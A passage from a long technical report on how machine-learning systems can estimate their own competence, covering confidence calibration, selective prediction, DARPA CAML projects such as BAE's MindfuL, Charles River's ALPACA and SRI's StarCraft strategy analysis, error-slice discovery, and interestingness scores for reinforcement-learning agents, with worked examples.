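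A successful trip also differs from one without errors. A robot can often recover from one misread image, but a single missed staircase may end the trip. One error can make others more likely, as when a wrong turn takes the robot to a place unlike any in its training data.

One reply is to require a much lower error rate on each image. The chance of at least one error on a trip is at most the sum of the chances for each image, whether or not the errors are independent. If the error rate on each of 100 images is at most 0.01 percent, at least 99 percent of trips will be free of errors. But showing an error rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent test images with no errors. The best expected calibration error (ECE) that Guo and colleagues achieved on their 110-layer network, 1.26 percent, is more than 100 times as large as the required error rate.

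A better reply is to treat the whole trip as one case. Engineers can collect forecasts of success for many trips and calibrate them against the results, or apply conformal prediction to a quantity such as arrival time. The guarantees then apply to trips. But the forecast now comes from a separate predictor of task performance rather than from the classifier's confidence score. That predictor is much closer to what DARPA asked for, and building it requires records of many trips under relevant conditions.

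### What errors cost, and when to abstain

A confidence score treats every error alike, whereas a car that brakes for a paper bag has made a much cheaper mistake than one that hits a child. This objection is easier to meet than the others, because an operator can combine the score with the costs. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the rule for a choice between two actions. Applied to the choice between relying on an answer and ignoring it, where ignoring it gains and loses nothing, the rule is to rely on the answer when the probability that it is correct is at least

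*t* = loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)

If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the threshold *t* is 0.8. Applying this threshold to a calibrated score provably gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. The score leaves out these gains and losses, which is an advantage because operators with different ones can use the same score.

An operator who decides from the score alone will always rely on the day-and-night detector, because its score of 0.9 is above the threshold. The operator gains 0.95 points per image by day and loses 3.55 at night, for an average gain of 0.5. An operator who knew about the night problem would ignore the detector after dark and gain 0.855 on average. The grouping loss causes this difference of 0.355 points, and changing the threshold cannot recover it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest multicalibration as a way to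 recover such losses with fewer resources than retraining the network.

The score for the top answer can also be too little information. If the car gives "empty road" a score of 0.97, the other 3 percent could belong to "paper bag" or "child". Weighing those possibilities requires calibrated probabilities for every class, which are harder to check because rare classes provide few examples.

In selective prediction, the classifier answers when its score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. Engineers measure the share of cases it answers and its accuracy on those cases. They can also guarantee a limit on its error rate, at a chosen level of confidence. If they fix the threshold in advance, and the classifier then answers 1,000 new test images and gets 10 wrong, its true error rate on the cases it answers is below about 1.7 percent, with 95 percent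 confidence. This guarantee holds only for cases from the same source as the test images.

The method works only if the classifier's scores are lower for the cases it gets wrong. With a constant score, the day-and-night detector would answer everything or nothing. Ovadia and colleagues found a serious failure of this kind in a test on bacterial DNA. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then included sequences from other classes in the test, for which no available answer was correct. Among answers with scores of at least 0.9, even the best method they tried was right less than 65 percent of the time.

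Abstaining also leaves the task undone. A system that reads X-rays can leave the difficult ones to a doctor, but a drone flying at speed still has to choose a direction. Whether abstaining is useful depends on what the machine can safely do instead, and the confidence score doesn't measure that.

### Before the image arrives

A dispatcher deciding in the afternoon whether to send a robot out that night has no night images yet, and therefore no scores. The dispatcher can instead forecast the detector's accuracy from its average score on old night recordings, which don't need to be labeled. This works only if someone has kept recordings by condition, the coming night resembles them, and the detector is calibrated for night images. The day-and-night detector does not meet the last requirement, because its average score on the recordings would be 0.9, which does not match its accuracy at night.

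A score also doesn't show why the classifier is uncertain. A 0.6 may result from fog, a dirty lens or two objects that look alike, and each calls for a different response. Some of the methods above provide a hint. A conformal list shows which labels the classifier could not rule out. Disagreement within an ensemble suggests that the input is unfamiliar, whereas agreement on middling probabilities suggests that it is ambiguous. Neither method identifies fog as the cause or predicts when it will clear. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) judged the camera input directly, without examining the vision system's output, but its predictor also needed an image to work on.

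### What a confidence score is good for

The objection about the consequences of errors largely fails, because an operator can supply that information. The objection about averages holds only for conditions that are rare or missing from the data. Distribution shift is still a problem, though better training and ensembles have reduced it. The most basic limits are that a confidence score covers only one output and only inputs already received, because these follow from what a confidence score is. Engineers can overcome them only by building a different forecast that covers a whole task and takes the expected conditions as its input.

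Within those limits, confidence scores are useful and take little computation. A person reviewing 1,000 images can use them to check the most doubtful ones first. A car can use them to decide when to rely more on its other sensors, as Guo and colleagues proposed. They can also feed into a forecast for a whole trip, as long as the forecast accounts for errors that occur together. All of these uses begin once the machine is at work. Deciding whether to send it out requires estimating how well it will perform in the conditions ahead, and someone, or the machine itself, first has to find out which conditions matter.

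## Learning which conditions performance depends on

The simplest way to find the conditions that affect a machine's performance is to ask people who know the task. For the simulated pursuer that chased a faster target, Allen proposed the target's top speed, starting distance and starting angle. Plots of the results confirmed that all three mattered. But a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and an expert may not guess which patterns in them hurt performance. DARPA therefore wanted software that could discover the conditions itself.

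BAE built its version, MindfuL, with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory under a three-year contract worth about $5 million. According to BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020), the first release could detect surroundings that a learning system had not been trained for. Later versions also forecast the system's strategy and performance.

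MindfuL monitored a neural network modelled on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. In Allen's tests, the network classified images by whether an obstacle stood within 6 metres of a simulated robot. Planer and Sierchio later used a similar network to estimate the distance to obstacles, and any obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre. They generated 80,000 images in Gazebo, a robot simulator, under conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. They trained the network on half of the images.

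### From images to topics

MindfuL first reduces each image to a tally of features. In Allen's version, a free program called ORB finds small distinctive patches, such as corners, and describes the pattern around each one. MindfuL then counts how often each kind of patch occurs in each part of the image.

A topic model sorts these features into groups. Researchers developed such models for text. Given thousands of newspaper articles, a topic model might put "goal", "referee" and "penalty" in one topic because they often occur together. It could then describe an article as 70 percent that topic and 30 percent another. MindfuL treats an image as an article and its features as the words, so a topic is a group of visual features that tend to occur together. The model describes each image as a list of topic shares that add up to 1.

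Many topic models need to know the number of topics in advance. MindfuL uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which adds topics as the data require. Statisticians explain the underlying Dirichlet process with a restaurant that never runs out of tables. When guest number *i* arrives and *n*ₖ people are sitting at table *k*, the probabilities are

P(join table *k*) = *n*ₖ / (α + *i* − 1)

P(start a new table) = α / (α + *i* − 1)

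Suppose α is 2 and eight guests are seated, five at one table and three at another. The ninth guest joins the larger table with probability 0.5, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new table with probability 0.2. Larger tables therefore tend to attract more guests, but a guest can always start a new one. In a topic model, the guests are features and the tables are groups, and a feature's placement also depends on how well it fits each group.

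If every image had its own separate restaurant, the "dark" group in one image would have no connection to the "dark" group in the next. The hierarchical version solves this by giving all the restaurants one menu, on which the dishes are topics. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), which uses the method for agents in changing surroundings, defines it in two lines:

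*G* ~ DP(γ, *H*)

*G*ⱼ ~ DP(α, *G*)

"~" means "drawn at random from", and DP stands for a Dirichlet process. *H* is a distribution over all possible topics, *G* is the shared list of topics with the popularity of each, and *G*ⱼ is the mixture of topics for image *j*. A larger γ tends to produce a longer list. Allen froze the list after training so that topic 9 would mean the same thing in new images as in old ones.

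The topics have numbers but no names, so people or other software have to label them. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* gives "dark", "rain" and "shiny" as examples of labels. Allen's team ran the ordinary AlexNet classifier on the images, and topic 9, which was common where the simulated ground looked like lava, got the label "volcano". The team also spent about four and a half hours adding labels such as "shadow" and "building close". Some topics still made no sense to people. Allen could not see what the images in topic 16 had in common, although the topic influenced one of the strategy forecasts. In *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics*, Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) acknowledge that this limits MindfuL's usefulness as an explanation, and they worked on generating labels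 automatically.

### Steering the topics towards performance

A topic model groups features that occur together, whether or not they affect performance. It might separate grass from gravel even though the network handles both equally well, and put glare and soft light in the same topic.

Allen used Shapley values to find which topics influenced MindfuL's forecasts. A Shapley value is the average change in a forecast when one piece of information is added, across every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose the average forecast of success is 0.9. Learning that a scene is dark lowers it to 0.6, learning that it is rainy lowers it to 0.85, and learning both lowers it to 0.4. Darkness changes the forecast by −0.3 if it is added first and by −0.45 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.375. The value for rain is −0.125, and the two add up to the total change of −0.5.

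In Allen's tests, the network's own answer about the obstacle influenced the performance forecast most. The topics differed little in importance, probably because each mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones.

BAE's researchers then added measurements of the network's performance and strategy to the topic model's training. Planer and Sierchio reported that this produced much more useful conditions. Babko-Malaya and colleagues call the result a multi-modal model because it takes several kinds of input. It can treat "missed obstacle" as one more word in an image's document. If glare often occurs together with missed obstacles, the model is more likely to give glare its own topic. The model can still estimate a live image's topics from its visual features, before the result is known. But because the topics now depend on one network's weaknesses, engineers may have to retrain the topic model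 after retraining the network.

### Comparing a new scene with past ones

MindfuL stores each past image as its topic shares, along with the strategy the network used and whether its answer was right. BAE claims that this cuts video storage by a factor of 40,000 or more, so that a year of video at 55 megabytes per second fits in less than 2 terabytes. But a year of such video takes up about 1,730 terabytes, so fitting it into 2 terabytes requires only about an 870-fold reduction. A 40,000-fold reduction would shrink it to about 43 gigabytes. The original images cannot be recovered from the topic shares, so any detail the topics miss is lost.

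To judge how familiar a new scene is, MindfuL compares its topic shares with those of every stored scene. The measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

*P*(*x*) is the share of topic *x* in the new scene, and *Q*(*x*) is its share in the past one. The result is zero if the two scenes have the same shares and grows as the shares diverge. The table compares a new scene with two past ones.

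| Topic | New scene | Past scene A | Past scene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Open ground | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Using natural logarithms, the relative entropy is 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 for scene A and 2.974 + 0.010 − 0.208 = 2.776 for scene B. Nearly all of scene B's value comes from darkness, which dominates the new scene but is almost absent from scene B.

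The order of comparison affects the result, which would be 1.61 instead of 2.776 if scene B were the new one. Allen's choice of order gives the most weight to topics that are prominent now and were rare before, which suits a warning about new surroundings. If a topic in the new scene had a share of exactly zero in the past scene, the result would be infinite, so the software has to give every topic at least a tiny share.

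MindfuL counts the stored scenes that are similar enough to the new one and alerts the operator if the difference from past experience is statistically significant. With 10,000 stored scenes, the whole assessment took less than two seconds. The measure also gave sensible results when Allen drove the robot along roughly the same path in ten simulated environments. Scores changed smoothly from one image to the next, and night scored as very different from most of the other environments.

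The alert alone cannot tell an operator whether the surroundings or the sensor has changed, because a damaged camera also makes scenes look new.

### When the strategy does not fit the condition

The obstacle network handles one image at a time and makes no plans, so its "strategies" are only groups of similar activation patterns. Allen took the outputs of 4,096 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer and had a program sort the images into 11 groups by these outputs. One group corresponded to night scenes, and others to shadows or red objects. People could find a meaning in nine of the 11 groups.

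Planer and Sierchio proposed checking for mismatches between strategy and conditions, such as a sunshine strategy used in the dark. This check depends on a close link between the two. In Allen's version, MindfuL predicted the right strategy from the topics for only 64 percent of about 48,000 images. If every mismatch had raised an alarm, more than a third of the images would have triggered one, and most of the alarms would have been false because the network rarely made mistakes on these images. Planer and Sierchio later reported 90 percent, which would still mean an alarm for one image in ten. A mismatch is better used as a reason to look at the network's past record with that strategy than as an alarm by itself.

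### When a condition is not the cause

A condition can accompany failure without causing it. Suppose every night image in a training set also shows a wall, and the walls cause the network's failures. A topic model may link the failures to darkness instead. Its forecasts will be accurate as long as darkness and walls occur together, but an operator who adds a headlight will see no improvement.

Separating the two requires an experiment or a causal model. Engineers can run the experiment in a simulator by showing the network the same scene in daylight and in darkness. Allen's ten environments came close to such a comparison, but recordings from real streets rarely include matched pairs. Shapley values do not separate the two either, because they measure what influenced MindfuL's forecast rather than what caused the network's error.

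Outside CAML, researchers use the term "error slice" for a group of similar cases on which a model often fails. They commonly test methods for finding error slices on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Networks learn to rely on the background, so researchers treat landbirds on water as a known error slice.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found that the background was only part of the explanation. They used networks that first predict concepts people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then classify the bird from these concepts alone, so researchers can change one concept and see how the answer changes. The network still labelled about 80 percent of landbirds on water correctly. In one group of failures, it had also wrongly judged the bird to be medium-sized. About 94 percent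 of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were practically all of those with a lake in the background. Together, the size and background concepts pushed the network towards the wrong answer.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened in the network's calculation. But the method needs a fairly complete set of labeled concepts, including 112 for bird parts in this test. It also cannot identify a cause that nobody included as a concept.

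### Unfamiliar scenes can be easy, and familiar ones hard

Familiarity is not the same as competence, so MindfuL's alert for unfamiliar scenes is useful only if unfamiliarity often goes with failure.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even recognising unfamiliar images is harder than it seems. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them were from those for the training images. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two were similar.

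MindfuL avoids part of this problem because ORB's features do not come from the network it monitors. A more serious problem for MindfuL is Li and colleagues' finding that a distance over all features includes many irrelevant ones. When the researchers kept only the features that best revealed a particular set of new images, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set worked poorly for others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. Relative entropy likewise adds up differences across all topics, so a new wall colour could raise the score as much as fog does. Steering the topics towards conditions that affect performance should help, but only with conditions that have affected it in the past.

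Other researchers report similar problems. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at detecting errors. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that in robots that handle objects, such techniques tend to declare failure too early. MindfuL's separate performance forecast was supposed to make up for this, but it did poorly on new obstacles.

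### Conditions missing from the data

A plausible explanation for that failure is that MindfuL had no examples from which to learn that a new kind of obstacle mattered. Allen's training images varied the weather, the light and the ground but did not contain the new obstacles. MindfuL also had few failures to learn from, since the network was wrong on only 2,083 of its 48,034 training images.

Language models can suggest conditions that nobody has listed. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked one to propose situations in which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and to propose others from descriptions of the images. A second model, which reads both images and text, then scored how well each object in the data fitted each proposal. The method kept a proposal only if the detector's error rate rose as the fit improved. It rejected "very distant cars", for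 example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

Looking at individual objects is important for robots. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that many earlier methods were built for classifiers that use the whole image, and are less suitable for detectors, where an object and its surroundings matter. Zhang and colleagues' method can express a relation such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which a list of separate tags cannot. Of the 102 conditions their method produced, 74 percent matched a failure pattern that experts had identified, compared with 36 percent of the 3,666 conditions produced by a method based on combinations of tags.

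The researchers also checked the ten objects that best fitted a discovered condition and found that 73 percent belonged to the corresponding expert-defined slice, compared with 63 percent for the tag-based method. Both figures are probably higher than an engineer would see in practice, because the researchers had replaced all errors outside the expert-defined slices with correct answers. In a more practical retraining experiment, extra training on bicycle images raised a detector's precision score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that emphasised partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6.

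Such methods are hard to compare. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate them and that no list of correct answers exists for real error slices. Researchers can instead test the methods on models with known weaknesses. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 such test cases, whose weaknesses come from misleading correlations, rare examples or wrong labels.

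The choice of data can change a method's score. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 on the ten-best measure for an earlier method called Domino, whereas Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for it on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues searched for slices in images from the training set, where landbirds on water are rare. They avoided the official validation images, which do not have the same link between bird and background, because using them would have given away information about the slices. This difference in data probably explains part of the gap. It also suggests that the methods work best when someone has already collected many examples of the cases that cause trouble.

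Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data limit what any such method can find. Their language model could generate the condition "cars occluded severely by trees" without many examples, but the data contained too few to test it. An engineer would still know from that condition which images to collect next.

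## Working out what strategy a trained system follows

An operator may know that a robot has trouble on wet floors without knowing what it will do there. Suppose two delivery robots each complete 90 percent of their test runs. One takes the shortest path and fails mostly on wet floors, where it slides into things. The other keeps wide of obstacles and fails mostly in narrow corridors, where it can't. Despite the equal success rates, a hospital with a wide, freshly mopped hall should send the second robot. DARPA therefore wanted systems to know their strategies and when these apply, as well as their chances of success.

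A machine's owner may not know what strategy the machine follows. *Summarizing agent strategies* gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that switches between several ways of covering a floor, depending on conditions its owner may not understand.

Success rates are a poor guide to such differences. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) studied eight learning algorithms on three Atari games. They compared agents whose training differed only in incidental details, such as the order of the data, and checked whether they still acted alike after a change to the game. Algorithms that produced high-scoring agents did not necessarily produce agents that acted alike.

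### ALPACA's two floors

Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes the first experiment in the company's ALPACA project. The team trained an agent on normal and slippery floors in MiniGrid, a simple simulated world of squares. The agent learned to take the shortest path on normal floors and to keep its distance from obstacles on slippery ones, presumably because a slip next to an obstacle could end in a collision.

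The team then tried to recover these strategies from the agent's behaviour alone. They recorded its paths over many runs and looked for clusters of similar paths. One simple way to do this is to plot each path by its length and its smallest distance from an obstacle. A direct path might be 10 squares long and pass 1 square from an obstacle, while a cautious one might be 16 squares long and stay 3 squares away. If the agent follows two distinct strategies, the points form two clusters. The company's plot showed clusters that matched different strategies.

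This method needs no access to the agent's internal calculations, unlike BAE's, which defined strategies by a network's activation patterns. Charles River Analytics concluded that its approach would also work for other learning systems. That is plausible, but the experiment was an easy test because the team had created the two conditions itself and the resulting paths looked clearly different. The company did not publish the number of runs, the number of clusters, or the share of paths that ended up in the right cluster.

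The company planned to repeat the work in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, and then on its campus robot. Published research under the same contract includes work on robots that plan routes around expected failures, but the company has not released comparable results on discovering strategies outside the grid world.

### What a causal model adds

ALPACA then linked conditions, strategies and results in a probabilistic causal model, which records which variables influence others and how strongly. Here the floor influences the strategy, and both influence success. Charles River Analytics built on an earlier DARPA project that used causal models to explain what learning systems do. The company has published no figures from ALPACA's model, so the numbers below are invented.

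| Floor | Strategy | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Short path | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Normal | Wide path | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Slippery | Short path | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Slippery | Wide path | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Across both floors, the agent succeeds on 87 percent of its short paths (481 of 550) and 81 percent of its wide ones (365 of 450). The wide paths have a lower success rate only because the agent mostly takes them on slippery floors, where every path is riskier. An operator who saw only the overall rates might mistakenly order the agent to take short paths.

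To predict the result of an order, engineers have to compare the strategies on the same mix of floors. Researchers write do(wide) for a wide path that someone imposes, as opposed to one that the agent chose. Half of the runs are on each floor, so

P(success | do(wide)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85

P(success | do(short)) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.69

The order to take short paths would therefore lower the success rate from its present 84.6 percent to 69 percent.

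Engineers can also use the model to predict what would happen if the agent's slip sensor broke. The agent normally succeeds on 72 percent of slippery runs, partly because it switches to wide paths. With a broken sensor, it would behave as it does on normal floors and take the short path nine times in ten. Its success rate on slippery floors would then be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 44 percent. Engineers could not predict this drop from the overall success rate or the rate for slippery floors.

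These answers depend on the causal model being right. If the agent also takes wide paths in cluttered rooms, and clutter causes failures, engineers have to separate the runs by clutter as well. They also need runs for every combination of path and conditions. If an agent always took wide paths on slippery floors, its runs would provide no evidence about short paths there, although engineers could force it to take some in a simulator.

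Other researchers have used causal models to explain single decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a method that learns a causal model while the agent trains, then uses it to answer questions about why the agent took one action rather than another.

### Strategies written as logical formulas

SRI International, another CAML contractor, published a much fuller account of its method in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied trained agents that play the war game StarCraft II. Each agent commands a small army that must destroy an enemy base. Terrain may block any of the three lanes to the base, and capturing a building on the way can bring reinforcements. The most valuable building, the Starport, provides aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

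The researchers compared three players over 1,000 games each. One followed six rules the researchers had written, one was a trained reinforcement-learning agent, and one acted at random. The rule-based player destroyed the base in 52 percent of its games, the trained agent in 13 percent and the random player in 4 percent.

The software describes each step of a game with 51 features, such as "the Starport is present" or "ground units are attacking the base". It then turns each game's trace into a list of several thousand numbers. Some measure how often a condition held, with more weight on early steps. Others measure how soon one action followed another, with a gap of one step counting for 0.37 and a gap of two steps for 0.14. The numbers therefore differ between a game in which an army attacks soon after advancing and one in which it advances and waits. The software groups games with similar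 lists, and it found four clusters for each of the two players it analysed.

| Player | Games | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 245 | With the way blocked and no Starport, often captured a building but usually lost its whole army |
| Rule-based | 224 | Stayed still, or captured a building and then stayed still |
| Rule-based | 224 | With the way clear, attacked the base directly |
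| Rule-based | 207 | Captured the Starport, then destroyed the base with aircraft |
| Trained | 535 | Usually tried to capture a building, then wandered and avoided the enemy |
| Trained | 205 | Lost its whole army while trying to capture a building |
| Trained | 158 | Captured the Starport, then attacked with aircraft |
| Trained | 2 | Too few games to describe |

The researchers described each cluster in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operators are:

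- X(*a*): *a* is true at the next step;
- F(*a*): *a* is true at some step from now on;
- G(*a*): *a* is true at every step from now on;
- U(*a*, *b*): *a* stays true until *b* becomes true.

Learned behaviour is rarely perfectly consistent, so the researchers added a version of G that requires *a* to be true for only a set share of the steps. Searching for whole strategies at once produced too many combinations. The software instead filled in two short templates. One links a condition to an action, and the other links an action to a goal. The first is

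F(*C* AND X(G[0, *d*; *r*](*A*)))

In this pattern, condition *C* holds at some point, and the player then takes action *A* in at least a fraction *r* of the next *d* steps. One result for the rule-based player's aircraft games was that the player had aircraft and then attacked the base with them for 60 steps, which was true of every game in the cluster.

A formula can be true without revealing anything about strategy, as when units move somewhere at some point. The software therefore compares the share of the player's games that satisfy a formula, *p*, with the share of the random player's games, *q*. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, the formula's score is

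*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

The score for each formula is its relative entropy, a measure MindfuL uses to compare scenes. A formula that is true in all of the player's games and half of the random games scores 0.69.

The score depends heavily on whether the random player ever did the same thing. When *q* is zero, the software replaces it with a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. A formula that is true in half of the player's games and none of the random ones then scores 10.82. One that is true in all of the player's games and 1 percent of the random ones scores only 4.6, although it describes the player far better. The random player also had aircraft in only 5 percent of its games, so almost any sustained use of aircraft would score well.

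The formulas for the rule-based player agreed well with its written rules, for example by linking direct attacks to an undefended base. This is stronger evidence than ALPACA's because the researchers could check the formulas against known rules. But they had chosen the 51 features partly with those rules in mind, so the software started with features suited to expressing them. The researchers set aside a tenth of the games for evaluation, but the paper gives no separate results for those games.

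The formulas are also weaker than the rules DARPA had suggested. "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" covers every dirt road, but Sequeira and colleagues' first template requires the response only once per game. A car that slowed on one dirt road and sped on ten others would satisfy it. Temporal logic can express the stricter rule, but neither template does.

### Raytheon BBN's search-and-rescue game

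Much less is public about Raytheon BBN's project, for which DARPA awarded $6 million in September 2019. Raytheon (2020) announced that its game-playing system would record the conditions and strategies behind its successes. The team would then apply it to a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Users would set the conditions, and the system would recommend what to do and report how competent it was under them.

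The announcement includes a sample report, but its figures are those of the first self-driving car in Zhou's example from a year earlier, so they are an illustration and not a test result. Raytheon appears to have published no results from the project, so it is unclear whether the system also recorded its failures. It would need to do so to estimate a success rate, because a strategy that works one time in ten would look perfect if only its successes were recorded.

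### How many strategies, and whose?

The number of strategies found depends partly on the method. SRI's software tried every number of clusters from two to ten, so it could never conclude that a player had only one strategy. It chose the number that gave the tightest and best-separated clusters, and for the trained agent it made a separate cluster out of two games in 900. An operator might also want a different number. Two strategies, short and wide, may be enough to plan a robot's route, while an engineer looking for faults might want to divide the wide paths further.

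The clusters also mix what a player did with what happened to it. SRI's software grouped games by conditions as well as actions, so some clusters partly reflect which map the player got. Losing a whole army is a result the trained agent was presumably not trying to achieve. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio instead clustered games by the agent's internal signals, such as its confidence in each action.

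People can avoid the problem of counting clusters by naming the strategies themselves. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) did this for an agent that collected fuel on an 8-by-8 grid while an adversary chased it. They labeled each step by what the agent reached next, such as the fuel nearest to it or the goal. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to predict the label from 132 features of the situation. One branch predicted that the agent would head straight for the goal if the goal was closer than the fuel nearest to the goal.

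The tree predicted 78 percent of the labels correctly, but its average accuracy was only 44 percent when every strategy counted equally. It was therefore much better at predicting common strategies than rare ones, and an operator may most need warning of the rare ones. The labels may also be wrong, since an agent that fled from the adversary and happened to run into some fuel would be labeled as seeking fuel. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "strategy" loosely.

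SRI's rule-based player clearly had strategies, because its program contained the rules. The same is true of the players in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which asks language models to infer hidden strategies from rock-paper-scissors games and continue the games accordingly. But a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to "keep wide on slippery floors", and the phrase may only be an observer's summary of many separate responses.

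Such a summary can still be useful if it predicts what the agent will do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's choice, and found that people often drew subjective conclusions from them that no observation could disprove. They proposed changing the game to check whether the agent responds as the explanation implies. ALPACA's strategies can be tested in a similar way. If the agent takes a wide route because the floor is slippery, it should return to the short path when engineers make the floor normal and change nothing else.

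### When the conditions are new

A rule that passes this test on two floors may still fail on a third. Suppose slippery floors in training were also shiny. One agent may have learned to keep wide when its wheels slip, and another when the floor shines. They would behave identically in training, so clustering would give them the same strategies. But only the second would keep wide on a shiny floor with good grip.

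*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observation alone cannot always settle such cases. In its example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure. Observers know the results of both treatments in ordinary patients. The system must then treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Two models of the world fit all the earlier observations equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20 percent of the new patients and the second for 80 percent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The system's choice depends on which model it has learned, and observers can't tell which from its past behaviour.

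Observers can sometimes use past behaviour alone to rule out at least one action in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues derived a test for when this is possible. Past behaviour is more likely to pass the test if the new condition was common in training, such as a blood pressure that many earlier patients had. But the result assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and always picks the action it expects to work best. SRI's trained agent, which destroyed the base in 13 percent of its games, was probably far from meeting either assumption.

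## Reading competence from a reinforcement-learning agent's own estimates

At every step, many reinforcement-learning agents compute estimates that an observer can't see in their behaviour. One neural network, the policy network, gives each available action a probability, and another, the value network, estimates the total reward the agent will collect from its present state onwards. In another part of its CAML work, SRI International turned these outputs into scores meant to show where an agent is competent. SRI calls the method interestingness analysis because an unusual score marks a moment that a person may want to inspect.

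The software runs a trained agent many times, records the outputs of the agent's networks, and computes several scores for every step, each from −1 to 1. Sequeira and colleagues described five scores in 2022. In *IxDRL* (2023), Sequeira and Gervasio added two more for agents that learn more than a policy and a value function.

### How the scores work

The value score rates the agent's prospects by the agent's own estimate:

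value = 2*V*₀₁(*s*ₜ) − 1

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, and *V*₀₁ is the value network's estimate after the software rescales it so that the lowest estimate in all the recorded runs becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Even an agent that loses every game has a step with a value of 1, because 1 only means the best prospects that agent had in those runs.

Goal conduciveness shows whether the prospects are improving, and how fast:

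goal conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 × *V*₀₁′))

*V*₀₁′ is the change in *V*₀₁ per step, which the software estimates from three recent steps. The sine and arctangent keep the result between −1 and 1. A rise of 0.01 per step gives 0.71, and a rise of 0.001 gives 0.10. A sharp fall may mean something unexpected has happened.

Confidence and riskiness come from the policy network. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the *n* available actions, from highest to lowest, then

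confidence = 1 − 2*J*, where *J* = −(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

riskiness = 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − 1

*J* is 1 when all the actions are equally likely and 0 when one action has all the probability. Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, *J* is 0.940 / 1.386 = 0.678, so confidence is −0.36. Riskiness is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Confidence is negative even though one action is seven times as likely as any other. The most likely action would need a probability of about 0.81 for confidence to reach zero.

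Riskiness is a misleading name for this formula. The researchers wanted to measure how much harm a wrong choice would do, using the gap between the estimated values of the best and worst actions. Their StarCraft agent did not estimate a value for each action, so they used the gap between the two highest action probabilities instead. They suggest this may still help identify steps where one action is especially bad. But probabilities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 give a riskiness of −0.98, close to the minimum, even though the agent would never choose the fourth action.

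Incongruity compares an estimate with what happened next:

incongruity = [*r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁)] / (highest reward − lowest reward)

Here, *r*ₜ is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. In the doughnut truck example, rewards run from −1,000 to +1,000, γ is 0.9 and the current estimate is 300. If the truck spends another step on the road, receives a reward of −100 and reaches a state with an estimate of 500, incongruity is (−100 + 450 − 300) / 2,000, or 0.025. If the gang catches the truck, the run ends and incongruity is (−1,000 + 0 − 300) / 2,000, or −0.65.

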